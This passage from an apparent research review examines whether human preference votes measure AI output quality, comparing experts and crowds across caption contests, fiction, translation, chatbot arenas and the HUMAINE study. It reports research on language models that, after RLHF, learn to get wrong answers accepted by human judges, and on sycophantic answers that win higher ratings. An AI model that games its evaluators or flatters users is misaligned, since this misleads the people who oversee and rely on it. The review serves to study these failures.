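| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance of at least one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
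| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | over 99.9% |

Jha supports the extrapolation by resampling the real comparisons, which changed the order 28% of the time, the same figure as in the table. But the table's figure is for six evenly spaced models, and the real ones were not evenly spaced. With their actual gaps, the same formula gives about 60%, so the match supports the extrapolation less than it seems to. The 28% also conflicts with the estimate that one pair has a 38% chance of swapping. Any swap changes the ranking, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong.

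The figure of 86% is therefore rough. It also assumes that the shifts would be just as large in a longer ranking, though having only two raters per group probably made them larger. But it is hard to dispute that a longer ranking is more likely to change, because more of its models have similar scores and a single swap is enough to change the order. Most such swaps would be between models a point or two apart, which a sensible leaderboard would show as nearly tied anyway.

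A ranking can be stable even when experts often disagree about individual items. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists compared research proposals written by AI systems. When two or more of them judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. Yet when the team dropped a random half of the judges, the new ranking had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full one. All the judges were computer scientists, so this test doesn't show whether other kinds of judges would produce the same ranking.

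Averaging does not help when labels are used one at a time. Every reversed label remains in the answer key of a benchmark that stores each pair's winner, and in the training data of a reward model trained on those winners.

### LLM judges and the crowd

LLM judges also depend on individual labels, because developers validate them by reporting how often they agree with people. Jha had three open-weight models judge a sample of 2,500 MultiPref pairs in both orders, and counted the pairs on which a model's verdict stayed the same when the order changed.

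| Judge | Agrees with experts | Agrees with crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

All three models agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. The difference shrinks to between 2.2 and 4.3 points when all pairs are included, and for two of the models that estimate is consistent with no difference. Answer order had a much larger effect, since swapping the two answers reversed the models' verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs.

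Nobody knows why the lean exists. Jha first blamed noisy labels, but noise would have made the lean largest for the steadiest judge, and that judge had the smallest lean. The models may have learned crowd workers' preferences in training, since developers often buy preference data from crowd workers. Jha couldn't test this without knowing what the models had trained on. Until someone does, anyone reporting that a judge "agrees with humans" should specify which group of humans they mean.

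### One editor, six workers and the contest's readers

The caption contest's labels come from readers who visit the magazine's website, but researchers who want extra judgements usually pay workers on a recruitment site. Zhang and colleagues compared six such workers with Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor and a co-author of the study.

In one test, the judges compared ten captions by Claude 3 Opus, a leading model in 2024, with the ten human captions that readers had rated highest, and chose the funnier group. The workers chose Claude's captions 35.4% of the time, and Mankoff chose them 1.6% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo, which Zhang and colleagues used as their automatic judge, chose them 54.4% of the time.

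Mankoff explained that the human captions were more concise and better phrased, "even independent from being funny". An editor may care more about phrasing than a reader does. He may also have recognized the machine captions by their wordiness, even without labels.

In the second test, which had a known answer, the judges compared captions that readers had ranked 1 to 10 with captions ranked 1,000 to 1,009. Mankoff picked the higher-ranked group 94.3% of the time (the published standard error implies about 70 comparisons). The workers picked it 57.5% of the time when they saw the cartoon and 59.2% when they read a description of it. The best automatic judge picked it 77.5% of the time.

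So the expert agreed closely with the contest's crowd, and a different crowd barely did. Some of the workers' trouble was probably effort. When they compared one caption with one other, they picked the higher-ranked caption 60.8% of the time. Ten captions a side should make the choice easier, because lucky and unlucky impressions average out. If the workers had judged all twenty captions as well as they judged pairs, their accuracy would have been about

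Φ(√10 × 0.274) = 81%,

where 0.274 is the point on the bell curve that corresponds to 60.8%. They did worse with groups than with pairs, which suggests that they skimmed. When Zhang and colleagues told them to find the funniest caption in each group first, they reached 63.7%.

Mankoff created the contest and spent years choosing the cartoons its readers enjoy, so his 94.3% isn't independent proof that readers recognise a funny caption. His judgement and theirs may agree because he helped form their taste or because he learned it.

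### Why one person should not match a mean of hundreds

It is easy to read a worker's 61% as incompetence, but a typical contest reader might not do much better. Suppose readers rate two captions like this:

| | Unfunny | Somewhat funny | Funny | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ten caption | 40% | 38% | 22% | 1.82 |
| Caption near rank 1,000 | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1.34 |

If a randomly chosen reader's opinions of the two captions are unrelated, the reader rates the top caption higher 48% of the time, the same 38% of the time, and lower 13% of the time. If readers had to choose, and ties split evenly, a single reader would agree with the ranking about 67% of the time. A majority of nine such readers would agree with it 86% of the time, and a majority of 101 almost always.

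This reader makes no mistakes but has individual tastes, which averaging hundreds of ratings cancels out. Mankoff did better than 67% because, compared with a random reader's, his taste was unusually close to the readers' average or unusually steady.

*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* asked Mankoff and four other specialists, including cartoonists and podcast hosts, to judge pairs of captions from 50 contests. It also trained GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs labelled with the readers' ranking. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the caption that readers ranked higher. The fourth row instead compares the experts with one another.

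| | Top caption against rank 1,000 or so | Rank 30 or so against rank 300 or so |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 78.0 | 61.6 |
| Majority of the five experts | 84.0 | 66.0 |
| Best expert | 85.3 | 68.0 |
| Two experts with each other | 77.3 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o, trained on readers' rankings | 82.4 | 63.2 |

The study describes the trained model as matching human experts, and it did match them at predicting readers' rankings, within the margin of error. But the experts were asked which caption was funnier, while the model was trained to predict readers' choices. Telling the model to imagine it was a New York lawyer or Mankoff himself raised its accuracy by three points at most, while examples of readers' choices raised it by about 15. The training most likely taught it this audience's taste, which is useful for a contest entrant but may not apply to other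 humour.

On the easier pairs, the experts agreed with each other about as often as they agreed with the readers. On the harder pairs, they agreed with each other more often than with the readers, and most of them preferred the lower-ranked caption in 17 of 50 cases. This could reflect a shared professional taste, though 50 pairs are too few to be sure. Scoring those 17 choices as errors makes sense only if the benchmark claims to measure what readers like.

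### Fiction, poetry and translation

A study of fiction found an outright reversal. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models did the same task. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of passages without knowing which were written by humans. No writer judged their own work.

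The models first worked from instructions and twenty sample excerpts. In a second round, the researchers trained GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Their results appear as odds ratios, which convert to these chances of choosing the AI passage:

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted AI, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
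| AI trained on the author, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| AI trained on the author, closeness to style | 74% | 80% |

The writers' votes on quality strongly favored human authors over prompted AI, while general readers' votes favored the AI. A benchmark's ranking would therefore have depended on which group's votes it used.

The judges' reasons help to explain why. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a second paper on the same experiment, reports that general readers mostly praised passages that flowed and were easy to follow, while the writers discussed the narrator's voice, imagery and what the characters' behaviour revealed. One general reader complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. The complaint is mistaken as a judgement of style, but it is a valid report of what the passage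 was like to read.

The writers preferred the AI once it had trained on the author's books, so any bias toward people trained like themselves was weak. They seem to have objected to particular features of AI prose. Among prompted passages, the more confidently a detection program identified a text as AI-written, the less the writers liked it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers did not rate such passages lower.

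The writers also agreed with one another more than general readers did. Their kappa (agreement beyond chance) on the quality of prompted writing was 0.41, against 0.08 for general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected this because general readers' tastes vary, but careless reading could also lower those readers' kappa.

Comparisons across separate studies are harder to interpret because the texts can differ as well as the judges. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, gathered five sets of judgements and found that readers favoured AI stories 57.6% of the time in one set with lay judges and 2.2% in one with literary experts. But the lay readers compared a small model with ordinary writers, while the experts compared chatbots from 2023 with stories from The New Yorker. Marco and colleagues also modelled each reader's choices from 17 features of the text.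 Lay readers' choices depended more on sentence length and readability, and experts' choices depended more on sentence rhythm, range of topics and changes of mood. These differences fit the reasons people gave in the Chakrabarty experiment, though the different texts may explain some of them.

The evidence on poetry is more limited. Marco and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which ordinary readers preferred AI writing even to canonical authors such as Shakespeare. No critics took part, so the study doesn't show how they would have judged the same poems.

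In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the output of leading machine translation systems, with the whole document in view. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' scores, and it clearly favoured human translations over machine ones. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd workers did. The professionals had more training but also a more detailed task, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, someone who doesn't know the source language well can't tell when a fluent translation has the wrong meaning.

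### Audits of votes

Instead of collecting a second set of votes, some researchers have checked existing ones. Three audits reached very different conclusions.

| | SciArena | BioMotion Arena | Surge AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people voted on | Answers about scientific literature | Animations of human movement | Chatbot answers on LMArena |
| Votes checked | 150, of which 133 could be judged | 150 battles | 500 |
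| Who checked them | Three of the study's authors | Two language-model researchers | Not stated |
| Method | Reviewed each recorded vote | Voted again without seeing the first vote | Not stated |
| Result | 9.0% wrong | 84.3% to 88.7% agreement | 52% disagreement |

SciArena is a site where researchers compare AI answers to questions about published science. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled votes from the site's public users, and one author reviewed each vote. They judged 98 votes clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%.

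This is a lenient test, because a reviewer who would have voted the other way can still call a vote debatable. In a stricter test from the same study, a second expert in a similar field voted independently on 400 comparisons that the recruited researchers had judged, and the two agreed 82% of the time. The 18% disagreement rate is twice the share of public votes that the authors called wrong. When the recruited researchers judged the same comparisons again at least two weeks later, they repeated their verdicts 94% of the time, so most of the disagreement between experts was probably a real difference of opinion.

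*Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used an unusually easy task. Models wrote code to animate a person as a set of moving dots, and 53 recruited participants chose the better animation. Anyone can see whether dots move like a person walking. The two experts who audited the votes agreed with each other about 95% of the time, and their expertise was in language models, not in movement. The audit is evidence that the participants paid attention, but it has little bearing on whether a crowd can judge a legal argument. As in MultiPref, disagreements between the crowd and the experts mostly cancelled out. OpenAI's o3 won 61.8% of the crowd's votes against a rival, and 63.2% and 64.7% of the two experts' votes.

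Surge AI gave the harshest verdict, calling LMArena's system broken in an undated article. Surge sells expert annotation, so it profits if customers distrust free public votes. The 52% figure could still be right, but the article leaves out how the company sampled the votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew how people had voted, and how it counted ties.

Surge also doesn't report how often two of its own reviewers would disagree, so the 52% is hard to interpret. MultiPref's paired experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons, which doesn't show that half of their verdicts were wrong. If Surge counted a tie against a narrow win as a disagreement, two careful reviewers could disagree close to 52% of the time.

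Surge's two examples are more convincing than its percentage. In one, a voter preferred an answer that claimed a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches, so the answer was false. Examples like this prove that voters sometimes prefer false answers. To estimate how often this happens, an auditor would need to draw votes at random, keep those with a checkable answer, and have two reviewers verify the facts separately without seeing the vote.

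### Choosing between experts and the audience

Experts, or simply people who check, should decide questions like the one about the cake pan. A cook with the wrong pan will find out later, but the voter chose an answer before baking anything. The same goes for a drug dose, a contract clause or a citation.

SciArena offers some evidence that knowledgeable voters do notice such things. The researchers who voted there favoured answers whose citations supported the text and marked down answers whose citations were irrelevant or contradictory, with coefficients of 0.155 and −0.154 in a Bradley–Terry fit. On Search Arena, a similar site for the general public, voters favoured answers with supporting citations and also those with irrelevant ones, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. The sites also differ in their questions and page design, but better-informed voters would seem to have little reason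 to want irrelevant citations.

Experts deserve this authority only where they know something relevant that other people don't. Ideation Arena's computer scientists judged proposals that nobody had tried, and their verdicts matched little more than half of the time. An expert can also be right about a question other than the one being asked. A writer may be right that a passage is full of clichés, but a reader who has never met them may still enjoy it.

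When a work is meant to please particular people, they are the right judges of whether it does. A caption that makes New Yorker readers laugh has succeeded with them, even if a comedian dislikes it. This argument supports asking the intended audience, not whichever crowd is convenient. Neither Mankoff nor the paid workers in the caption tests belonged to that audience, but Mankoff predicted its taste far better. If the intended audience is hard to reach, an expert who knows it may be a better substitute than a crowd from outside it.

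Many products need both kinds of judge. For a chatbot that explains test results to patients, it makes more sense to ask doctors whether the explanations are accurate and patients whether they can follow them than to ask everyone which answer is "better". *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), which sets out a way of evaluating very short Spanish fiction, recommends a similar division, with experts assessing the stories against literary standards and general readers reporting on accessibility and engagement.

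The expert and crowd results should be kept separate. In the fiction experiment, trained writers chose prompted AI passages 27% of the time and general readers chose them 57% of the time. Averaging the two groups equally gives 42%, a mild preference for human writing that neither group had. A publisher of literary novels and a publisher of light fiction would each learn more from one group's figure than from the average.

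Jha could not make this comparison with two other well-known preference datasets. In PRISM, only one person judges each conversation, and HelpSteer2 provides combined scores without identifying the annotators.

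## Whether people's preferences track the quality a benchmark names

Even well-chosen judges can produce labels that measure something other than the quality a benchmark names. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar problem with a US healthcare algorithm meant to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs, on the assumption that the neediest patients cost the most. But Black patients had less access to care, so they had generated much lower costs than white patients with the same needs, and they made up only 18% of the patients the algorithm selected. Better cost predictions would not have helped, because cost was the wrong target. Similarly, a model that predicts votes perfectly can still judge quality poorly.

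### Four kinds of evidence

Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of construct validity. Four matter most for preference labels, and the table gives an example of what each would require.

| Evidence | Caption ratings | Votes on a medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The labels cover the whole construct (content validity) | Ratings reflect originality, if "funny" includes it | Votes reflect accuracy as well as clarity |
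| They agree with other measures of it (convergent validity) | Highly rated captions make people laugh aloud | Doctors approve of the winning answers |
| They don't follow unrelated things (discriminant validity) | Ratings don't depend on the day a reader saw the caption | Votes don't depend on how confident an answer sounds |
| They predict real outcomes (predictive validity) | People pass the cartoon on to friends | Patients make better decisions |

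Checking whether a benchmark covers the quality it names requires a definition of that quality. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmark articles they reviewed defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The meanings of "helpful" and "funny" are also contested, but a benchmark's builders can still choose one meaning and state it, as Jacobs and Wallach recommend.

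Agreement between measures can mislead when they share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of two scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, which may agree closely because both treat arrests as crimes. Two chatbot leaderboards would also agree if voters on both favoured confident answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* therefore asks for both high correlations between measures of the same ability and lower correlations between measures of different abilities.

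### What an overall verdict leaves out

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) estimated how much different kinds of error lower crowd workers' ratings of a text. One group of workers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models. Another group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less.

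Raters may have noticed the false statements without minding them much, or they may have missed them. Missed errors probably explain a good part of the result. Refusals are easy to see, but checking a fact takes work, and the workers agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). The estimates also relied on the workers' own error marks, so they left out any error that no worker spotted.

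Asking about accuracy separately only partly solves the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different request. Such an answer is irrelevant but no more likely to be false, yet the workers marked it down for factual errors, apparently because they had already decided it was bad. Psychologists call this a *halo effect*. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) describes an earlier case of the same problem in machine translation, where people struggled to score a translation's faithfulness separately from its fluency.

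### Tests with a known right answer

To test whether tone affects perceived accuracy, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either cautiously or with great authority. Crowd workers looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The workers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in normally worded ones, although the researchers found fewer. Tone therefore moved the workers' judgement of accuracy in the opposite direction from the researchers'. The researchers admit that their checks were not strictly unbiased, and cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left fewer claims to get wrong.

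Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people could recognise correct answers from models trained to win approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. One of the study's reward models was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers paid people to judge the models' answers to reading-comprehension questions and solutions to programming problems, produced before and after RLHF. The training barely changed how often the models were correct.

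| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

After training, the judges in the second row did worse than a coin toss. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or about 3,700 words. Reading all of it in that time would require around five times the usual reading speed. The judges were not careless, since most were teachers, writers, editors or students and they earned twice as much for a correct verdict. The questions were also within human ability, because people with no time limit produced the answer key. The experiment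 is therefore strong evidence about hurried judgements of material that people cannot fully check, and weaker evidence about votes on short, familiar questions.

When no answer key exists, researchers can build a quality difference into the items. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write three versions of each of 30 legal documents, using prompts designed to make some versions better than others. Practising lawyers who compared two versions chose the intended better one 66.9% of the time. When lawyers instead scored the versions against a list of criteria, the intended better one had a win rate of only 54.2%. Some of the lawyers' departures from the intended ranking may not be mistakes, because the prompts may not always have produced the intended difference in quality.

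People penalize faults that are visible on the page. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that voters marked down answers to research questions when the citations did not match the answer's own reference list. *Search Arena* (2025), which studied votes on a public site for answers based on web searches, found no significant penalty for citations that contradicted the claims they were supposed to support. This may be because a reader can spot a mismatch with the reference list without leaving the page but has to open the source to discover a contradiction, though the two studies also differed in their voters and questions.

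### What HUMAINE recorded

Prolific, a company that sells researchers access to paid participants, runs a continuing study, HUMAINE, of what drives people's votes. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the method. A participant picks a topic and sends each message to two unnamed chatbots at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant chooses a winner or a tie for each of task performance, communication style, smoothness of interaction, and trust and safety, then names an overall winner. Participants earn £9 an hour and typically spend about 15 minutes on a comparison.

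Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, from June 2026, covers 51 models, 23,707 people in the UK and US, and 50,769 votes with a clear winner. Prolific tried to predict each winner from the conversation, using features such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, along with quality scores from a language model. The predictions were right only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

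Several attempts to improve the predictions failed. Having a language model read both answers and pick a winner changed accuracy by about a point, even when the model also saw the participant's earlier reasoning. Prolific then had a model explain people's choices and turned the explanations into features such as "commits to a recommendation". When it scored the conversations for these features without knowing the winner, predictions became 1.4 points worse. The explanations had sounded convincing, which is a good reason to distrust plausible explanations of why a crowd voted as it did.

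The 66% accuracy doesn't show how much people agree. If every pair of answers split the population 66 to 34, a predictor that always picked the majority's choice would be right 66% of the time, and no predictor could do better without more information about the voter. Accuracy could also be 66% if people agreed almost completely but the features missed what mattered to them. Each HUMAINE conversation has only one judge, so the votes can't distinguish these cases. Prolific plans to ask the same people to repeat their comparisons, which would show how much of the other 34% comes from inconsistency. Measuring how much comes from differences of opinion would also require showing each conversation to other people.

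Other evidence suggests that individual judgements vary a lot. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) had people rate the same material as text and as audio. One person's rating of a text had a reliability of 0.241, and averaging about nine people's ratings raised the reliability to 0.738.

Participants' five answers in HUMAINE also overlapped heavily. Prolific used *factor analysis*, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could produce the correlations among many answers, and found that one factor accounted for 65% of the variance. Most of what people recorded was probably a single impression of which chatbot they preferred. Ratings also overlapped in an earlier pilot, which asked 514 people for 30 ratings of each chatbot. Petrova and colleagues could not statistically separate "task effectiveness" from "reasoning and understanding".

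The 65% and the 66% are probably similar by coincidence, although Prolific suggests that the 65% sets a natural ceiling on prediction and explains the 66%. The first is a share of variance explained and the second is a share of winners picked correctly, so they are on different scales. A useless predictor would explain 0% of the variance but still pick 50% of winners. A predictor that recovered a participant's overall impression perfectly would pick the overall winner almost every time.

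In about 42% of votes, one chatbot won on nearly every quality, and in another 41%, the winner led on some qualities and tied on the others. In the remaining 17%, people chose an overall winner that they had marked as worse on at least one quality. A single preference label doesn't show which quality the winner did worse on, which a developer would want to know if it was trust.

Trust was also the hardest quality to compare. Petrova and colleagues found that 65% of comparisons on trust and safety ended in a tie, while only 10% of comparisons on the overall winner did. Most conversations were ordinary requests for information, so they may never have tested whether a chatbot was safe. An overall vote based on such conversations gives little evidence about safety, however many people vote.

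### Age, background and personal habits

Prolific found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1% of the variation in how much people write in their optional comments, which it uses as a measure of engagement. It describes this result more broadly, as 1% of how people judge. A separate test found almost no association between demographic groups and the pattern of a person's five answers (0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1). Both results suggest that demographics are a poor guide to an individual, but neither directly measures how much demographics affect which chatbot someone prefers.

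The earlier HUMAINE paper emphasised how much model rankings varied with raters' age. Across 28 models, rank within an age group differed from overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British adults under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

These findings are compatible. Suppose 52% of younger people and 48% of older people prefer model A to model B. Age then explains 0.02² / 0.25 = 0.16% of the variance in votes, so it is almost useless for predicting one person's choice. Yet A ranks above B among younger people and below it among older people. If several models are that close together, a slight difference in taste can move one of them several places, so a leaderboard still needs a representative sample.

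People's habits of judging seem to persist. Participants who had once produced a particular pattern of answers, such as preferring a chatbot for its style while everything else tied, were on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to produce it again. Prolific adds that a model's share of wins can differ by 25 to 40 points between these patterns. Part of that gap arises because the patterns are derived from the votes themselves, so a well-written but inaccurate chatbot will do well among votes decided by style.

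A person's past votes helped predict whether they would choose a winner or call a tie, but not which chatbot they would choose. Prolific is now giving participants psychological questionnaires to see whether personality explains more than demographics do, but it has not published results.

### Substance, flattery and length

To find out what people reward, Prolific related 49,383 of the votes to features of the answers.

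| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio within models | Chance of winning an otherwise even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy (flattery and agreement) | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

An odds ratio of 1.28 means that being one standard deviation ahead on a feature multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 1.28. In an otherwise even match, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 56% (1.28 / 2.28). The "within models" column accounts for each model's overall strength, as a Bradley–Terry fit does, so it comes closer to showing what happens when the same model gives a more flattering answer than usual.

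Prolific concludes that the crowd rewards substance more than surface. It counts "taste wins", in which the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering, and "cheap wins", in which a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering won. Taste wins outnumbered cheap wins by 2.49 to 1. But most votes seem to be neither. In mid-2025 taste wins led by about 10 percentage points, and at a ratio of 2.49 to 1 the two kinds together would make up only 23% of votes.

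A language model scored these features, which limits what "substance" can mean. In the earlier paper, GPT-4.1 read each transcript and rated how far the user had achieved their goal, without checking the answers against outside sources. Its instructions counted a user's explicit complaint as a sign of failure, and 92.6% of conversations scored 4 or 5 out of 5. If the June scores used similar instructions, the link between substance and votes may partly reflect users voting for answers that satisfied them. A false answer would also count as substance if the user believed it and the scoring model failed to detect the error. The result is therefore consistent with the experiments in which people accepted persuasive errors.

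The evidence that people reward flattery is more convincing, because Prolific found almost no correlation between sycophancy and substance (0.04), and adjusting for substance left the effect unchanged. The effect is larger in the pooled votes (1.33) than within models (1.12), which implies that the models that win more often also flatter more, at least by these scores. Prolific instead attributes the larger pooled figure to weak models that happen to flatter, but that would make the pooled figure smaller than the within-model one.

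Prolific has a commercial interest in the finding that paid members of the public have good taste. It also keeps the conversations private so that developers can't train models on them. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from rescoring the answers with another model or checking their facts.

### Why longer answers win elsewhere

HUMAINE's result for length is unusual. The table below converts several published estimates into the chance that an answer one standard deviation longer than the other answer wins an otherwise even comparison. The studies standardise length in different ways, so only large differences between rows mean much.

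| Site | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| *Search Arena* | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 56% |
| SciArena | 54% |
| Compar:IA | 52% |
| HUMAINE | 49% |

Zhao and colleagues collected the first three estimates in their study of SciArena. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare chatbots. It found that longer answers had 8.3% higher odds of winning after adjusting for formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure.

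Statistical controls explain little of HUMAINE's result. Verbosity had an odds ratio below 1 even before Prolific accounted for model strength, and it had almost no correlation with substance, so adjusting for substance would hardly change the ratio. Controls matter more for the French estimate. One of the vocabulary controls is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which automatically falls as a text gets longer. Controlling for it probably removed part of the effect of length, so the 8.3% may be too low.

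How Prolific defined length is a more likely explanation. Prolific reports that only about 15% of winning answers were the wordier of the two. If it had counted words, nearly every pair would have had a longer answer, and with an odds ratio close to 1, about half of the winners would have been the longer answer. The 15% makes sense only if most pairs counted as equally wordy, so Prolific probably used a coarse score for wordiness, perhaps one that a language model assigned. Such a score may capture padding, which people could well dislike even while they prefer longer answers that say more.

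The interface may also affect how people vote. HUMAINE participants have to continue for at least three exchanges, and half of their conversations reach six or more, so they read a lot of text before voting. On Compar:IA, only 11% of votes followed more than one message. Bold text had a much smaller advantage in those longer conversations, which fits the idea that first impressions fade. But visitors chose whether to continue, so the conversations may have differed in other ways.

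The sites' prompts also differ. About 72% of HUMAINE conversations were requests for information, and only 2.4% were requests for technical help. People may welcome a long answer more when they need working code than when they ask about last night's match. No study has compared the sites using matched prompts.

The French data run to July 2026, and longer answers also won in *RSI Arena* that autumn, so the preference for length hasn't disappeared as models and voters have changed. Prolific could test this most easily by publishing each answer's word count and repeating its analysis. Until then, its result is reasonable evidence that people don't reward padding, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to length.

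### Agreement with other benchmarks

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the earlier HUMAINE ranking but 13th on HELM, a collection of automatic tests of knowledge and reasoning. Petrova and colleagues see this as a gap between technical accuracy and human preference. Both rankings could be right, because a pleasant conversation and a correct exam answer are different things, but a high place in one ranking is poor evidence for a high place in the other.

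If style distorted votes, removing its effect might bring a preference ranking closer to tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this on the French votes. Their full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. But comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. Either the adjustment removed real quality along with the effect of style, or the outside benchmarks measure something that neither ranking captures. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

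### What happens after the vote

A vote records a person's opinion at the end of a conversation. Evidence of whether the chatbot helped that person has to be collected later, and there isn't much of it.

*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether people prefer the advice that helps them make correct decisions. In the study, 98 people judged whether 40 claims were true and could request advice in one of eight styles. Overall, accuracy rose from 56% to 72% after advice. Participants' favourite style, which surrounded the relevant fact with loosely related background, raised accuracy by about 10 points, but this gain was not statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about 22 points, and a plain statement of the key evidence also raised it a lot, but both styles ranked in the middle for preference.

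Participants learned after every claim whether they had been right, so they could have noticed which advice worked. Many said they preferred short, easy advice. They did rank deliberately misleading advice near the bottom. But each style appeared with only five claims of its own, and some sets of claims may have been easier to correct than others. Sabouri and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and it needs repeating with every style applied to every claim.

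In two experiments, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher than other answers and trusted the model more. The paper also reports that sycophantic answers made people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on AI. The answers people rated higher therefore had worse effects on them, although a change in intentions may not lead to a change in behaviour.

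The answer that seems best during a lesson may not be the one that teaches the most. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) classified students by how they had used ChatGPT. Gains lasted less well among students who had it do the work than among those who had it explain things. Students chose how to use it, so those who had it do the work may have been weaker or busier. However, the paper finds the same gap between assisted work and unaided learning in other experiments, some of which assigned the type of use at random. None of this evidence compares students' votes with their later test results, as a benchmark for AI tutors would need to do.

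There is even less evidence on **continued use**. HUMAINE asks people how likely they would be to use the winning chatbot again, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.52 when the chatbot had won on nearly everything and 4.27 when it had lost on at least one quality. These answers, given minutes apart, are somewhat consistent, but Prolific doesn't report whether anyone used the chatbot again. People's own estimates of benefit aren't a safe substitute for measuring it either, since *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate how much AI helps them with simple tasks.

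Whether a brief won its case would be a poor test of lawyers' preferences because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a strong brief can lose when the facts or the judge are against it. A better design would randomly assign people to chatbots from different places on a leaderboard, hide the chatbots' names, and measure how well people complete a task with a known result. A follow-up some weeks later could check what they had learned and whether they still used the chatbot. If the higher-ranked chatbots helped people more, that would be the most direct evidence that votes track helpfulness. Published work on the arenas seems to contain no such experiment.

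### When preference is what the benchmark measures

The best defence of preference labels is that some products exist to be liked. If a benchmark is presented only as a measure of which caption New Yorker readers enjoy more, their ratings are direct evidence of that, even if the ratings depend on brevity or rhythm. The same defence applies to ratings of bedtime stories, playlists or the tone of a chatbot's small talk.

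This defence does not cover votes based on a mistaken belief about which answer gives people what they want. One way to identify such votes is to ask whether people would change them if they learned more. Someone who voted for a caption because it made them laugh would rarely change their vote, except perhaps on learning that the joke was stolen. A patient who preferred a clear explanation of a drug dose would certainly change theirs on learning that the dose was wrong, because they wanted a safe dose all along.

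The defence also weakens when the voter doesn't bear the consequences. An employee may prefer the chatbot that writes the most flattering reference for a friend, while the future employer needs an honest one. In the sycophancy experiments, part of the harm fell on the people around the user.

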